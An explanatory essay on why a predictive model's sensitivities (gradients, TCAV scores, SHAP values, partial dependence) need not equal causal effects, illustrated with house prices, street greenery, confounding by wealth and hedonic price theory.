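# When decision makers read a predictive model's sensitivities as causes

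## Sensitivities, causes and house prices: the basic ideas

A predictive model is a formula or program, fitted to past cases, that estimates an outcome nobody has observed yet, such as the price a house will fetch. Analysts measure the model's sensitivity to an input by changing that input slightly and recording how far the estimate moves. Decision makers usually want to know a causal effect, which is how far the real outcome would move if they changed something in the world. People readily mistake a sensitivity for a causal effect. This confusion is older than machine learning. Economists have dealt with it for five decades in regressions of house prices, which they use to value things that are not sold separately, such as a pleasant street.

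Suppose a city has a model that estimates house prices from street photographs. Its analysts find that the estimate rises steeply as the greenery in a photograph increases. An official sees their chart and proposes planting trees along the barest streets to raise property values.

The official has merged three questions: what changes the model's prediction, what changes the price buyers pay, and what the change is worth to the residents. The chart shows only what changes the prediction. Planting might raise real prices by the amount on the chart, by much more, or hardly at all. Even a correct figure for the rise in prices would not necessarily equal the residents' gain, partly because different people may move in once a street improves.

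### What the model computes

Law, Paige and Russell (2018), in *Take a Look Around*, built a model of this kind for London. They gathered sale prices for 40,470 streets, a Google Street View photograph and an aerial photograph of each street, and the usual facts about the houses: size, age, type, distance to a park and access to jobs. On streets held out of the training data, the housing facts alone accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of price, and adding both types of image raised this to 85%. When they held out the entire borough of Southwark, the figures were 69% and 77%. So the images added information about prices, even for a part of the city that was not in the training data.

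Law and colleagues trained a network on photographs that nobody had labelled for greenery. The network estimated the part of the price that the housing facts left unexplained, and they compressed its output into a single score for "visual desirability". The top-scoring photographs show narrow streets, Georgian and Victorian fronts with large sash windows, and plenty of vegetation. The lowest-scoring ones show motorways, overpasses and blank frontages with no greenery. The score runs from −0.21 to 0.30, and in their linear model a rise of 0.1 goes with a price about 13% higher. Trees, brick and old windows appear together in these photographs, and the score does not distinguish between them.

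Here x is everything the model receives about a house, y is the house's price, and the prediction function f turns x into an estimate, f(x). Mullainathan and Spiess (2017, *Journal of Economic Perspectives*) describe fitting as a search for a function, judged only by how close its estimates are to y for new cases from the same population. They also use house prices as their example, fitting several methods to 10,000 American homes with 150 recorded characteristics and testing them on 41,808 others. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, accounted for 45.5% of the variation in log values, against 41.7% for ordinary least-squares regression. Mullainathan and Spiess warn against presuming that an algorithm built to estimate y well also has good coefficients.

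The sensitivity of the model to one input xⱼ is the gradient

∂f/∂xⱼ,

the change in the estimate per small unit of change in xⱼ, with the other inputs fixed. For a photograph the inputs are the brightness values of single pixels, and no official cares about a pixel. People care about concepts: properties that a human would recognise, such as greenery or disrepair, and that a model may represent without having them as labelled inputs. The simplest way to put a number on greenery is

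c(x) = green pixels ÷ all pixels.

An analyst can compute such a share and use it as an ordinary input to the model. Alternatively, the analyst can find a direction in the network's activations that represents greenery and measure the sensitivity along it, as TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) does. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs, and plotting the SHAP values for greenery against the amount of greenery also shows how the estimate rises and falls. These sensitivities and SHAP values all describe the model f.

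### Setting a feature and merely observing it

The definition of a causal effect starts from outcomes that nobody can see side by side. Athey and Imbens, in the same issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, give each unit one potential outcome for every level of a treatment. For a street, let Y(1) be the price of its houses if it has trees and Y(0) the price if it has none. The average causal effect of trees is

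E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E means the average over streets. Each street either has trees or lacks them, so one of its two prices is always missing. A predictive model learns from a different quantity, the gap between streets that have trees (G = 1) and other streets that do not (G = 0). That gap splits into two parts:

E[Y | G=1] − E[Y | G=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G=1] + { E[Y(0) | G=1] − E[Y(0) | G=0] }.

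The term before the plus sign is the effect of the trees on the streets that have them. The term in braces is the price difference that would remain between leafy and bare streets if someone felled every tree. This difference comes from confounding, in which a third factor, such as the wealth of a district, influences both the trees and the prices, so that the two move together more than the effect of one on the other would explain. Athey and Imbens illustrate this with the minimum wage. States with a high cost of living may choose higher minimum wages, so comparing employment between states with high and low minimum wages mixes the effect of the minimum wage with the effects of other differences between those states.

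Confounding need not flatter the trees. Han, Heblich and colleagues (2024), in *Cool cities*, studied house sales in Toronto and point out that it can push either way. Leafy neighbourhoods may have better schools, which makes trees look more valuable than they are. In dense and sought-after neighbourhoods land is too expensive to leave under trees, which makes them look less valuable. Their data bear out the worry:

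| Comparison in Toronto | What goes with more trees |
|---|---|
| Homes in postcodes above and below the median tree cover, no adjustment | Prices about 8% higher (and more rooms per home) |
| Ordinary regression that tracks each postcode over time, with controls | Prices about 0.06% lower per percentage point of tree cover |
| Only the change in tree cover that an invasive beetle caused by killing ash trees | Prices about 1% higher per percentage point of tree cover |

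Only the beetle estimate can reasonably be read as causal, because the old pattern of ash planting had little to do with later changes in house prices. A model trained on Toronto sales could have a positive or slightly negative sensitivity to trees, depending on which comparison dominated its training data, and its forecasts might be good enough to use in either case.

### The hedonic regression

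Economists' standard tool for such questions is the hedonic regression, a regression of a product's price on its characteristics. For houses it usually looks like this:

ln P = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε.

P is the price, the x's are characteristics such as floor area, bedrooms or tree cover, and ε is everything the regression leaves out. The slope β₁ is the implicit price of x₁, expressed in proportional terms because of the logarithm. Law and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical properties, one with a single bedroom and one with two. The difference between their prices is the implicit price of the extra bedroom.

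A hedonic regression is therefore also a prediction function, and its gradient in x₁ is the coefficient β₁, which appears in the results table. An official who reads the coefficient on tree cover as the effect of planting trees on house prices makes the same inference as one who reads a neural network's gradient that way. Both inferences go wrong for the same reason whenever ε contains something correlated with tree cover.

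In Law and colleagues' own linear model, adding one variable changes the signs of other coefficients, even though the houses are the same. The coefficient on bedrooms is −0.153 when the equation includes only the housing facts and 0.082 once the visual score is added. The coefficient on age also changes sign, and all four estimates are significant at the 1% level. Law and colleagues took some care over confounding by training the visual score only on what the housing facts could not explain, and they list density, foliage and pollution as factors that a later model should include. Their score is still a good predictor, but its causal meaning is uncertain.

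A lever is something a decision maker can change to cause a change in the outcome they care about. Strong predictors are often not levers. In *Urban Greening Strategies and Ecosystem Services* (2025), a study of house prices in Tianjin, distance to the central business district ranks above every other input, but planners cannot change that distance for an existing building. They can plant trees, though these are a lever only if they also have a causal effect on the outcome.

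### Forecasters and planners

Not every decision needs a causal effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both would profit from a study of rain, but of different kinds. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff. The gain from a little more of the action is

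dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

An umbrella has no influence on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only ∂π/∂X₀ is left. The size of that term depends on whether it will rain, which is a matter of prediction. A rain dance has no value in itself, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the payoff depends entirely on whether dancing brings rain. Costs aside, planting trees purely to raise property values is like a rain dance, though a city that also wants shade benefits whether or not prices rise. The model's gradient ∂f/∂x does not appear in the expression, and it can stand in for ∂Y/∂X₀ only if the two agree.

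Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that umbrella problems require a small error in the estimate of Y, however biased the coefficients behind it are. Their examples include lenders judging borrowers' creditworthiness and regulators deciding where to send health inspectors. Law and colleagues suggest using their London model for mortgage assessment, which is also an umbrella problem. A lender estimating a house's sale price can use greenery as a predictor even if trees have no effect on prices, as long as leafy streets remain expensive. The same lender would need causal effects to advise a borrower on which renovations would pay for themselves.

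In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription. In their fitted model, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts are less likely to. Both patterns hold among the simulated customers because heavy users who need the product encounter and report more bugs, and the sales force gives its best discounts to people it expects to lose. Both patterns help a finance department forecast revenue. But if a team trying to retain customers read these patterns as causes, it would conclude that it should ship more bugs and cut discounts, although in the simulation encountering a bug lowers renewals and a discount slightly raises them.

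The company would notice this mistake, because nobody believes that bugs retain customers. A similar mistake about trees is easier to miss, since the causal story is plausible and quite possibly true. The Tianjin study computed the visibility of trees from 13,280 street images and used SHAP to interpret a model of housing prices in six districts. In the results section, a rise in the tree index from about 0.06 to 0.12–0.16 is "associated with" price increases of 8–10%. In the abstract, "housing prices rise by about 8%–10%", and the study recommends target ranges of greenery to planners. But the study compares neighbourhoods with one another and does not track prices on any street before and after trees were planted. Adding the measures of green structure to an ordinary regression raised the share of price variation it explained from 55.1% to 57.2%, which is a fair reason to keep them in a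 forecast but little evidence of what planting a tree would do to prices. *Evaluation of green space influence on housing prices using machine learning* (Xu, Chen and Du, 2025) uses a random forest for Lucas County in the United States and likewise presents the result as the "impact" of visible green space on prices.

An accurate model can still mislead a planner, because its accuracy depends on the correlations in the data staying the same, and the planner changes the conditions that produced them. Suppose leafy streets are expensive mainly because rich districts pay for trees. If the city plants trees in poor districts, trees stop being a sign of wealth, and the pattern that made the model accurate disappears. The same model would also be a poor way to check the result. Once new photographs show the young trees, it will raise its estimates for those streets whether or not any buyer offers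 more, so the city would record a success either way.

Public agencies meet a related problem when they use predictions to decide whom to help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, survey such systems in courts, hospitals, schools and social services, and conclude that some fail to improve people's outcomes even where the predictions are accurate. One of their cases is an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on student success. The agency has an estimate of E[Y(0) | X], how a pupil with characteristics X is expected to fare without help. To choose whom to help most effectively, it needs E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], how much difference the help is expected to make, and the pupils at greatest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most. Liu and colleagues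 add that an agency may have good reasons to put the neediest first anyway, but ask that it make that choice knowingly.

Researchers have used several methods to study how sensitivities differ from causal effects. Algebra gives the conditions under which the two are equal, though not how often those conditions hold. In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that generates the data, so the true effect is known, but only for that invented world. Editing a concept in a photograph and rerunning the model is a real experiment on the model, but it doesn't show what buyers would do. Natural experiments, in which an accident like Toronto's beetle changes some places and not others, provide evidence about actual prices in the places and years where the accident happened. Randomized trials choose by chance which places get the change, so they give the strongest evidence about the outcomes they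 measure. Studies of people are needed to find out whether officials and researchers actually mistake sensitivities for causes.

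## Why a model's sensitivity can differ from the causal effect

A network that takes street photographs as input has no separate input for greenery, so analysts usually use TCAV to measure its sensitivity to greenery. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV to measure how much a concept matters to an image classifier, for example, how much stripes matter to the prediction "zebra".

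### How TCAV works

The analyst starts with two sets of photographs. One shows the concept, here leafy streets, and the other usually consists of random images. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 images from a search engine.

A network processes a photograph in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The analyst picks one layer, runs both sets of photographs through the network and records the activations there. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension for every neuron in the layer. The analyst then fits a linear classifier, which looks for a flat boundary between the leafy streets and the other images. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the leafy side.

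The next step measures how the output responds to a small move in that direction. Let a(x) be the activations for photograph x and let h be the rest of the network, from that layer to the output. The sensitivity for x is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v, as ε goes to 0.

In a classifier h is the score for one class, and x runs over the images of that class. In a price model h would be the estimated log price, and x would run over the streets of interest. The TCAV score is the share of cases with a positive derivative:

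TCAV = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of photographs).

Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if the "concept" images are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images. But the test only screens out unstable vectors, so a vector that consistently points towards streets that are both leafy and rich will pass.

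The score gives the direction of a concept's influence but not its size. A score of 0.9 means that a small step along v raises the estimate for 90% of the photographs, but the rise could be a hundredth of a percent or ten percent. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the sign of S(x) and that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that if everything after the chosen layer is linear, with weights w, then S(x) = w · v for every photograph, so the score can only be 0 or 1. This is usually the case at the layer just before the output in common image networks such as ResNet, so a concept with a negligible influence on the estimate can score 1 there.

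### Trees and wealth: a worked example

Suppose that house prices in a city follow the rule

log price = 0.02 × tree cover + 0.10 × neighbourhood wealth,

plus noise unrelated to either. Both variables are standardized, so one unit is one standard deviation, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The causal effect of one more unit of tree cover is 0.02, or about 2% on the price. Wealth is a confounder.

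Take first a model that has tree cover as its only input. Streets with one more unit of tree cover are on average 0.6 units wealthier, so the model's coefficient is

0.02 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.08,

four times the causal effect. It is the right coefficient for forecasting from tree cover alone.

Now give the model a measure of wealth in which half of the variance is noise, such as average income from a small survey. Among streets with the same survey figure, the leafier ones are still wealthier. One more unit of tree cover goes with

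(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.37

units of extra wealth, so the coefficient on trees is 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.37, or about 0.057. An analyst could fairly report that the model "controls for income", and yet the control has removed only about two fifths of the bias.

With perfect wealth data the coefficient on trees is 0.02, and the gradient of the model is (0.02, 0.10) in tree cover and wealth. This model's sensitivity to trees equals the causal effect. A concept vector can still bring the bias back. Imagine a layer with two neurons, one for tree cover and one for wealth. Some versions of TCAV skip the classifier and take the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of photographs, which Wenkmann and Garreau list among the variants in use. Leafy streets differ from bare ones in wealth as well as in trees, in the ratio 0.6 to 1, so the vector points along (1, 0.6). The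 derivative along it is

(0.02, 0.10) · (1, 0.6) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08.

TCAV scales its vectors to length one, which would turn 0.08 into 0.069. Keeping the first entry at 1 makes the step equal to one unit of tree cover. The model separates trees from wealth perfectly, but the analyst's choice of photographs has mixed them together again.

A well-fitted classifier avoids this in the toy case. If the label "leafy" depends only on tree cover, wealth adds nothing to the classification, so the best boundary lies at a fixed level of tree cover and its normal is (1, 0). The derivative along (1, 0) is 0.02, which is correct.

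### Why real networks offer no such clean direction

The toy case makes the classifier's task easier, partly by giving each concept its own neuron. Real networks commonly spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Suppose the first neuron responds to tree cover plus brightness, the second responds to brightness alone, and brightness is unrelated to tree cover. The network's estimate is 0.02 × tree cover + 0.05 × brightness, which equals 0.02 × (first neuron) + 0.03 × (second neuron). Adding trees to a photograph raises only the first neuron, so the direction of the concept is (1, 0) and the true sensitivity is 0.02. But a classifier must subtract brightness to isolate tree cover, so its normal is (1, −1). The derivative along that normal is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the TCAV score would be 0 and the analyst would report that trees lower the estimate for every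 street.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use the term "distractor" for a signal like the brightness here. They constructed a two-dimensional model with no sensitivity to a concept and then rotated the distractor. The sensitivity along the classifier's normal changed with the distractor's angle, while the sensitivity along the difference of means stayed at zero. They recommend measuring sensitivity along the difference of means. Their result depends on the distractor being unrelated to the concept, but street photographs also contain signals like wealth, which is related to trees. The difference of means gives the right answer in the brightness example and the wrong one in the wealth example, while the classifier does the reverse.

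The classifier can also fail when every concept has its own neuron. Analysts tend to pick clear examples, which leaves a gap between the two sets that many boundaries can separate equally well. Common classifiers use the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Take four photographs, written as (tree cover, wealth), with leafy streets at (1, 1) and (3, 0) and bare streets at (−1, −1) and (−3, 0). A boundary based on tree cover alone separates them perfectly and is 1 unit from the nearest streets. A tilted boundary with the normal (1, 1) is 1.41 units from them, so the classifier uses that one. The derivative along (1, 1) is 0.12, which is worse than the 0.08 from the difference of means. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier of this type will use a correlated feature even where the concept's own features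 give 100% accuracy, provided the correlated feature also separates the examples nearest to the boundary.

Third, the concept labels may be biased. The people who label photographs may call a street leafy partly because it looks well kept. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) study cases where a hidden influence affects both the images and their concept labels. In their synthetic data, the resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew. Their proposed correction assumes that the hidden influence is unrelated to the outcome. That would be hard to defend for house prices, since whatever makes a street look well kept probably also affects house prices there.

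Kim and colleagues inadvertently show that a concept vector can represent more than the concept itself. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for the concept "CEO", the three most similar were pinstripes, because the vector also represented what chief executives wear. Wenkmann and Garreau summarize later experiments on networks that found concept vectors entangled with related concepts.

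### When the sign reverses

Confounding can also reverse the direction of a sensitivity, as the estimates for Toronto suggested. Suppose air pollution lowers log prices by 0.04 per unit, prosperity raises them by 0.10 per unit, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 because busy, prosperous districts have more traffic. A model with pollution as its only input has the slope

−0.04 + 0.10 × 0.5 = +0.01.

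A city that read this slope as a causal effect would conclude that cleaner air lowers property values. The slope is positive whenever the correlation between pollution and prosperity exceeds 0.4. Adding a measure of prosperity that is half noise brings the coefficient to about −0.011, which has the right sign but is little more than a quarter of the true size. With perfect data on prosperity, the coefficient is −0.04, the true effect. Even then, a concept vector built as the difference between polluted and clean streets points along (1, 0.5) and gives a sensitivity of +0.01. The TCAV score, which shows only the direction of the effect, would be 1. That direction is wrong, because the model's estimate falls for every street when pollution alone rises.

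### Conditions for a causal reading

A sensitivity equals a causal effect only under several conditions. The first is that the concept vector is clean, meaning that it changes the intended concept and nothing else.

The model's derivative must also be accurate, and accurate predictions do not guarantee this. Suppose the true relationship is 0.02t and the fitted model is 0.02t + 0.001 × sin(100t). The model's error never exceeds 0.001, which is too small for any test of predictive accuracy to detect against the noise in house prices, yet its slope swings between −0.08 and 0.12. A random forest's predictions move in steps, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) notes that derivatives are unsuitable for random forests. Analysts can instead use the change in the prediction over a wider interval, but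 they must choose the interval. *Bagged Polynomial Regression and Neural Networks* (2022) reports a case in which simple polynomial models predicted as well as neural networks but had derivatives more consistent with theory.

Derivatives are least reliable where data are scarce. Very few motorways are lined with mature trees, so a model's estimate for such a road is an extrapolation, and nothing in training made it likely to be accurate.

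The next two conditions concern the other variables in the model, and a result by Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, states them precisely. They start from the partial dependence plot, a common chart for showing how a model responds to one feature. To draw the point for tree cover t, the analyst sets tree cover to t for every street in the data, leaves the other features C as they are, and averages the predictions:

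PD(t) = E_C[ f(t, C) ].

In causal inference, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door formula gives the average outcome if someone set tree cover to t in the world, written do(T = t):

E[ Y | do(T = t) ] = E_C[ E[ Y | T = t, C ] ].

If a predictive model f(t, C) approximates E[Y | T = t, C] well, the two right-hand sides are approximately the same. Zhao and Hastie call this a curious coincidence. The plot shows a causal effect if C satisfies the back-door criterion, meaning that C accounts for every common cause of trees and prices and includes nothing that trees affect.

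The first part rules out unmeasured confounders. In the example above, models with half-noise wealth data or no wealth data both fail it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that omitting a variable can change the slope even if the variable's influence on price is simple and does not alter the effect of trees. For the slope to stay the same, one also needs an assumption such as the omitted variable being independent of the feature, and few characteristics of a neighbourhood are independent of its trees.

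The second part rules out controlling for consequences. Suppose 0.015 of the 0.02 comes about because trees cool the street. A model that includes street temperature holds it fixed when tree cover changes, so its coefficient on trees is 0.005. The model is correct, but a planner who relied on that coefficient would undervalue trees by three quarters. In Zhao and Hastie's car example, Japanese cars get much better mileage than American ones, but American cars have engines more than twice as large on average. When a model holds engine size and the other characteristics fixed, the mileage gap becomes much smaller. A buyer choosing between two actual cars would want to know the larger gap, because it includes the difference due to engine size.

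Some variables are both causes and consequences of the variable being studied. Wealthy districts plant trees, and trees may attract wealthy residents. A model that omits wealth then gives a confounded estimate of the trees' effect, while adding wealth removes any part of the effect that comes from attracting wealthy residents.

Adding a control can also introduce bias, even when trees do not affect it. Suppose a street can earn conservation status for historic landscaping or for fine architecture. The old landscaping explains today's trees, and the architecture raises prices. Across the whole city, landscaping and architecture are unrelated. But among streets with conservation status, those without fine architecture must have historic landscaping, so leafy streets tend to have plainer buildings. A model that includes conservation status but not architecture will therefore underestimate the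 value of trees. Zhao and Hastie's second diagram has this structure.

Zhao and Hastie apply the result to the best-known data set in the hedonic literature, which covers 506 areas around Boston and which Harrison and Rubinfeld gathered in 1978 to estimate willingness to pay for clean air. They trained three machine learning models on it and plotted the partial dependence of house prices on nitrogen oxides. Predicted prices hardly changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per ten million and then dropped, whereas Harrison and Rubinfeld's theory assumed a smooth relationship. One of the three models behaved erratically just below that level. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. A causal reading also requires that pollution affect none of the other inputs. They consider this assumption quite reasonable, but it is open to doubt,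 because the inputs include the percentage of lower-class residents and dirty air may drive better-off households away.

The same data contain a reversed sign like the one in the pollution example. In the raw figures, prices rise with distance from Boston's employment centres. Once the model holds the other characteristics fixed, prices fall with distance, but substantially only very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie interpret this as people paying to live near the centre, which is plausible, but the plot alone could not have established it.

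A causal reading also requires that the outcome not cause the feature. Zhao and Hastie illustrate this with a student whose grade depends on hours of study. A teacher can estimate the hours from the grade, perhaps very well, but giving the student extra points will not add to the hours already spent. Similarly, rising house prices may prompt owners to spend more on their front gardens. A model that estimates prices from photographs will then have a positive sensitivity to gardens even if no buyer cares about them.

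Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a theorem that combines several of these conditions. They measure the average change in a model's prediction when a feature switches from absent to present, with all other features held fixed. This change is nonzero for every direct cause of the outcome and zero for every other feature if the model exactly reproduces the probabilities in the data, the data faithfully reflect the causal structure, no relevant variable is missing, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. The theorem identifies direct causes, but it does not give the total effect of changing one.

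When some causes are missing from the data, Cheng and colleagues accept a stand-in, a measured variable that the missing cause influences. This suits their purpose of checking whether a model's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't suit a planner deciding what to change. In the tree example, the standardized survey figure for income has a coefficient of about 0.055, almost as large as that of trees, yet changing people's answers to the survey would not affect prices.

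The last condition is that people go on behaving as they did when the data were collected. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes, because people adjust to the new rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose every other condition holds and 0.02 is the true effect of one unit of tree cover under present arrangements, in which owners plant most of the trees. The city starts a planting programme large enough to add one unit, and owners respond by planting half a unit less than they would have. Tree cover rises by only half a unit, so prices rise by 0.01. The effect of each unit may also shrink if buyers pay for trees partly as a sign of careful neighbours, because a tree planted by the council is weaker evidence of that.

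An existing policy can create a pattern in the data that a new policy would destroy. Zhao and Hastie recount the work of Caruana and colleagues, who trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their death rate was lower because the hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to treat them as low-risk would withdraw the care that had kept their death rate down. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that introducing a predictive model into an agency's decisions is itself a change of programme, and that the model's developers should study it as one.

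Few applications satisfy all of these conditions, and some of the conditions cannot be checked with the training data. Zhao and Hastie say that partial dependence plots should not replace a randomized experiment or a carefully designed observational study, and suggest using the plots to find hypotheses that such studies can test.

### Intervening on a model and intervening in the world

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also use causal language about explanations, but without any of these conditions. They argue that attribution is itself a causal problem, and that the method behind SHAP makes sense only as an intervention on the model's inputs.

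SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction. It estimates what the model would predict if only some of the features were known, so it needs a rule for filling in the rest. One rule averages over streets that match the known features, and the other averages over all streets. The rules agree if the features are independent, but otherwise they can give quite different results.

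Janzing and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that ignores one of its two inputs. Suppose half the streets are wealthy, and all the wealthy streets and no others are leafy. The model takes wealth and trees as inputs but uses only wealth, predicting 1 for a wealthy street and 0 for any other. The average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain for a wealthy, leafy street. Under the first rule, knowing that the street is leafy implies that it is wealthy, which raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. If the wealth is already known, the trees add nothing. SHAP averages the two contributions, 0.5 and 0, and gives the trees 0.25, although the model does not use them. Under the second rule, setting the trees to "leafy" doesn't change the distribution of wealth, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5 and the trees get zero.

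They conclude that the second rule is right, because an attribution should describe what happens to the output when somebody sets an input. For a set of inputs T and the remaining inputs R, the formula is

E[ Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T) ] = E[ f(x_T, X_R) ].

This is the partial dependence formula again. To justify it, Janzing and colleagues distinguish between an object's true features and the numbers entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output, and the justification needs no other causal knowledge. They say they are not discussing causal relations "in the real world outside the computer".

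Zhao and Hastie need demanding conditions to read the formula causally, while Janzing and colleagues need almost none. The two claims are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Zhao and Hastie's outcome is the price Y, and Janzing and colleagues' is the prediction Ŷ. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…”*, distinguishes explaining a machine from explaining the real world. Explaining the real world requires assuming that, among streets with the same C, tree cover is unrelated to the price each street would have at any given level of tree cover. For the machine, this assumption holds automatically because the prediction depends only on the inputs, with no hidden factors.

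The model with tree cover as its only input shows how both claims can be true. Raising its input by one unit causes its output to rise by 0.08, as anyone with access to the program can confirm, but planting one unit of trees raises prices by 0.02. Zhao makes the same point with a joke about a small boy who sees the television rain forecast come true five days in a row and asks whether the weatherman is the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The forecast predicts rain very well, but changing it would change what viewers expect without affecting the weather.

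Many users of attribution methods do not distinguish a model's sensitivity to a variable from the variable's causal effect. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) finds that a variable's Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, does not reflect its causal relationship with the outcome, and that removing a variable with a high Shapley value need not even worsen the model's predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, concludes that attributions are causal only under assumptions that studies rarely state and that hold even less often.

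Even claims about how the model itself responds are less secure for concepts than for inputs. An analyst can set an input directly, but greenery in a photograph is a pattern across thousands of pixels and appears alongside houses, cars and pavements. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that the relationship between a high-level concept and the model's prediction can be confounded. For example, the model with perfect wealth data has a sensitivity to trees of 0.02, but an analyst who compares its estimates for leafy and bare photographs will find a difference of 0.08 per unit of tree cover, because the leafy photographs also show wealthier streets. To measure the model's sensitivity to trees, the analyst has to change only the trees in a photograph.

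## Sorting and capitalization: what a house-price effect does and does not measure

Even with an unconfounded estimate of how trees affect house prices, such as Toronto's from the beetle infestation, a city cannot use that figure to measure how much residents gain. One buyer and one seller agree on each price, and other households may value the same trees quite differently. A large planting programme also changes the housing market itself.

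### What the slope of a price function measures

Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, set out the theory behind hedonic regression. He treats a product as a bundle of characteristics that buyers cannot take apart or recombine. Two six-foot cars do not make one twelve-foot car, because nobody can drive both at once, and nobody can combine the trees of one street with the kitchen of a house on another. As a result, an extra unit of tree cover may cost more on some streets than on others, and the price function p(g), where g is tree cover, can curve.

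A household with income y cares about g and about the money it has left for everything else. Rosen's bid function θ is the most it could pay for a house with tree cover g and still reach a given level of utility u:

U(y − θ, g) = u.

The slope of θ is the household's marginal willingness to pay, the amount it would give up for a little more tree cover. This usually falls as g rises. The household does best at the house where its bid curve just touches the price function, and where two curves touch, their slopes are equal:

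∂θ/∂g = ∂p/∂g at the chosen g.

A builder's offer curve gives the lowest price at which the builder would supply each kind of house for a given profit. Builders choose the points where their offer curves touch the price function, on the opposite side from buyers' bid curves. The price function is the joint envelope of many buyers' bid curves and many builders' offer curves. Rosen points out that the envelope alone does not identify the curves that form it. There are two exceptions, neither of which describes a real city. If all buyers were identical, the price function would coincide with their common bid curve, and the price gap between any two houses would equal what the difference was worth to every buyer. If all builders were identical, the price function would trace their common offer curve.

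The implicit price is thus exactly right for a small change at the point the household chose, but it can be badly wrong for a large one. Suppose the implicit price of tree cover in a city is 2,000 + 500g dollars per unit, where g is the number of units on the street. Household A, on a street with 2 units, faces an implicit price of $3,000, and household B, on a street with 4 units, faces one of $4,000. B's kind of house costs $7,000 more than A's, which is the sum of the implicit prices between 2 and 4 units.

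The city now proposes to raise A's street from 2 units to 4. A could have bought a house with 4 units for another $7,000 and did not, so the improvement is worth at most $7,000 to A. The exact value depends on how fast A's willingness to pay falls with each unit, and A's choice does not reveal that. If it falls by $100 a unit, the two extra units are worth $5,800 to A. If it falls by $1,500 a unit, they are worth $3,000. B did pay the extra $7,000, so the same two units are worth at least that much to B.

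### The problem Epple and Bartik found

Rosen proposed recovering the missing curves in two steps. The analyst first estimates the price function and computes the implicit price each household faces. The analyst then relates those implicit prices to the quantities households chose and to traits such as income and age, as if estimating an ordinary demand curve.

In 1987, Dennis Epple and Bartik (*The Estimation of Demand Parameters in Hedonic Price Models*) separately identified a flaw in the second step. As Banzhaf (2015) explains in *Panel Data Hedonics*, the data show only one point on each household's demand curve, and unmeasured tastes influence both the quantity a household chooses and the implicit price it ends up facing.

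A little algebra shows the damage. Let household i have marginal willingness to pay aᵢ − bg, where aᵢ is its taste for trees and b is the rate of decline that the analyst wants to know. At the chosen street this equals the implicit price, so

aᵢ − bgᵢ = 2,000 + 500gᵢ, which means aᵢ = 2,000 + (500 + b)gᵢ.

Whatever b is, households that care more about trees live on streets with more tree cover. An analyst who plots implicit price against tree cover gets a line that rises by 500 per unit. This line only reproduces the price function and does not depend on b. Every value of b fits the data equally well, given a suitable spread of tastes.

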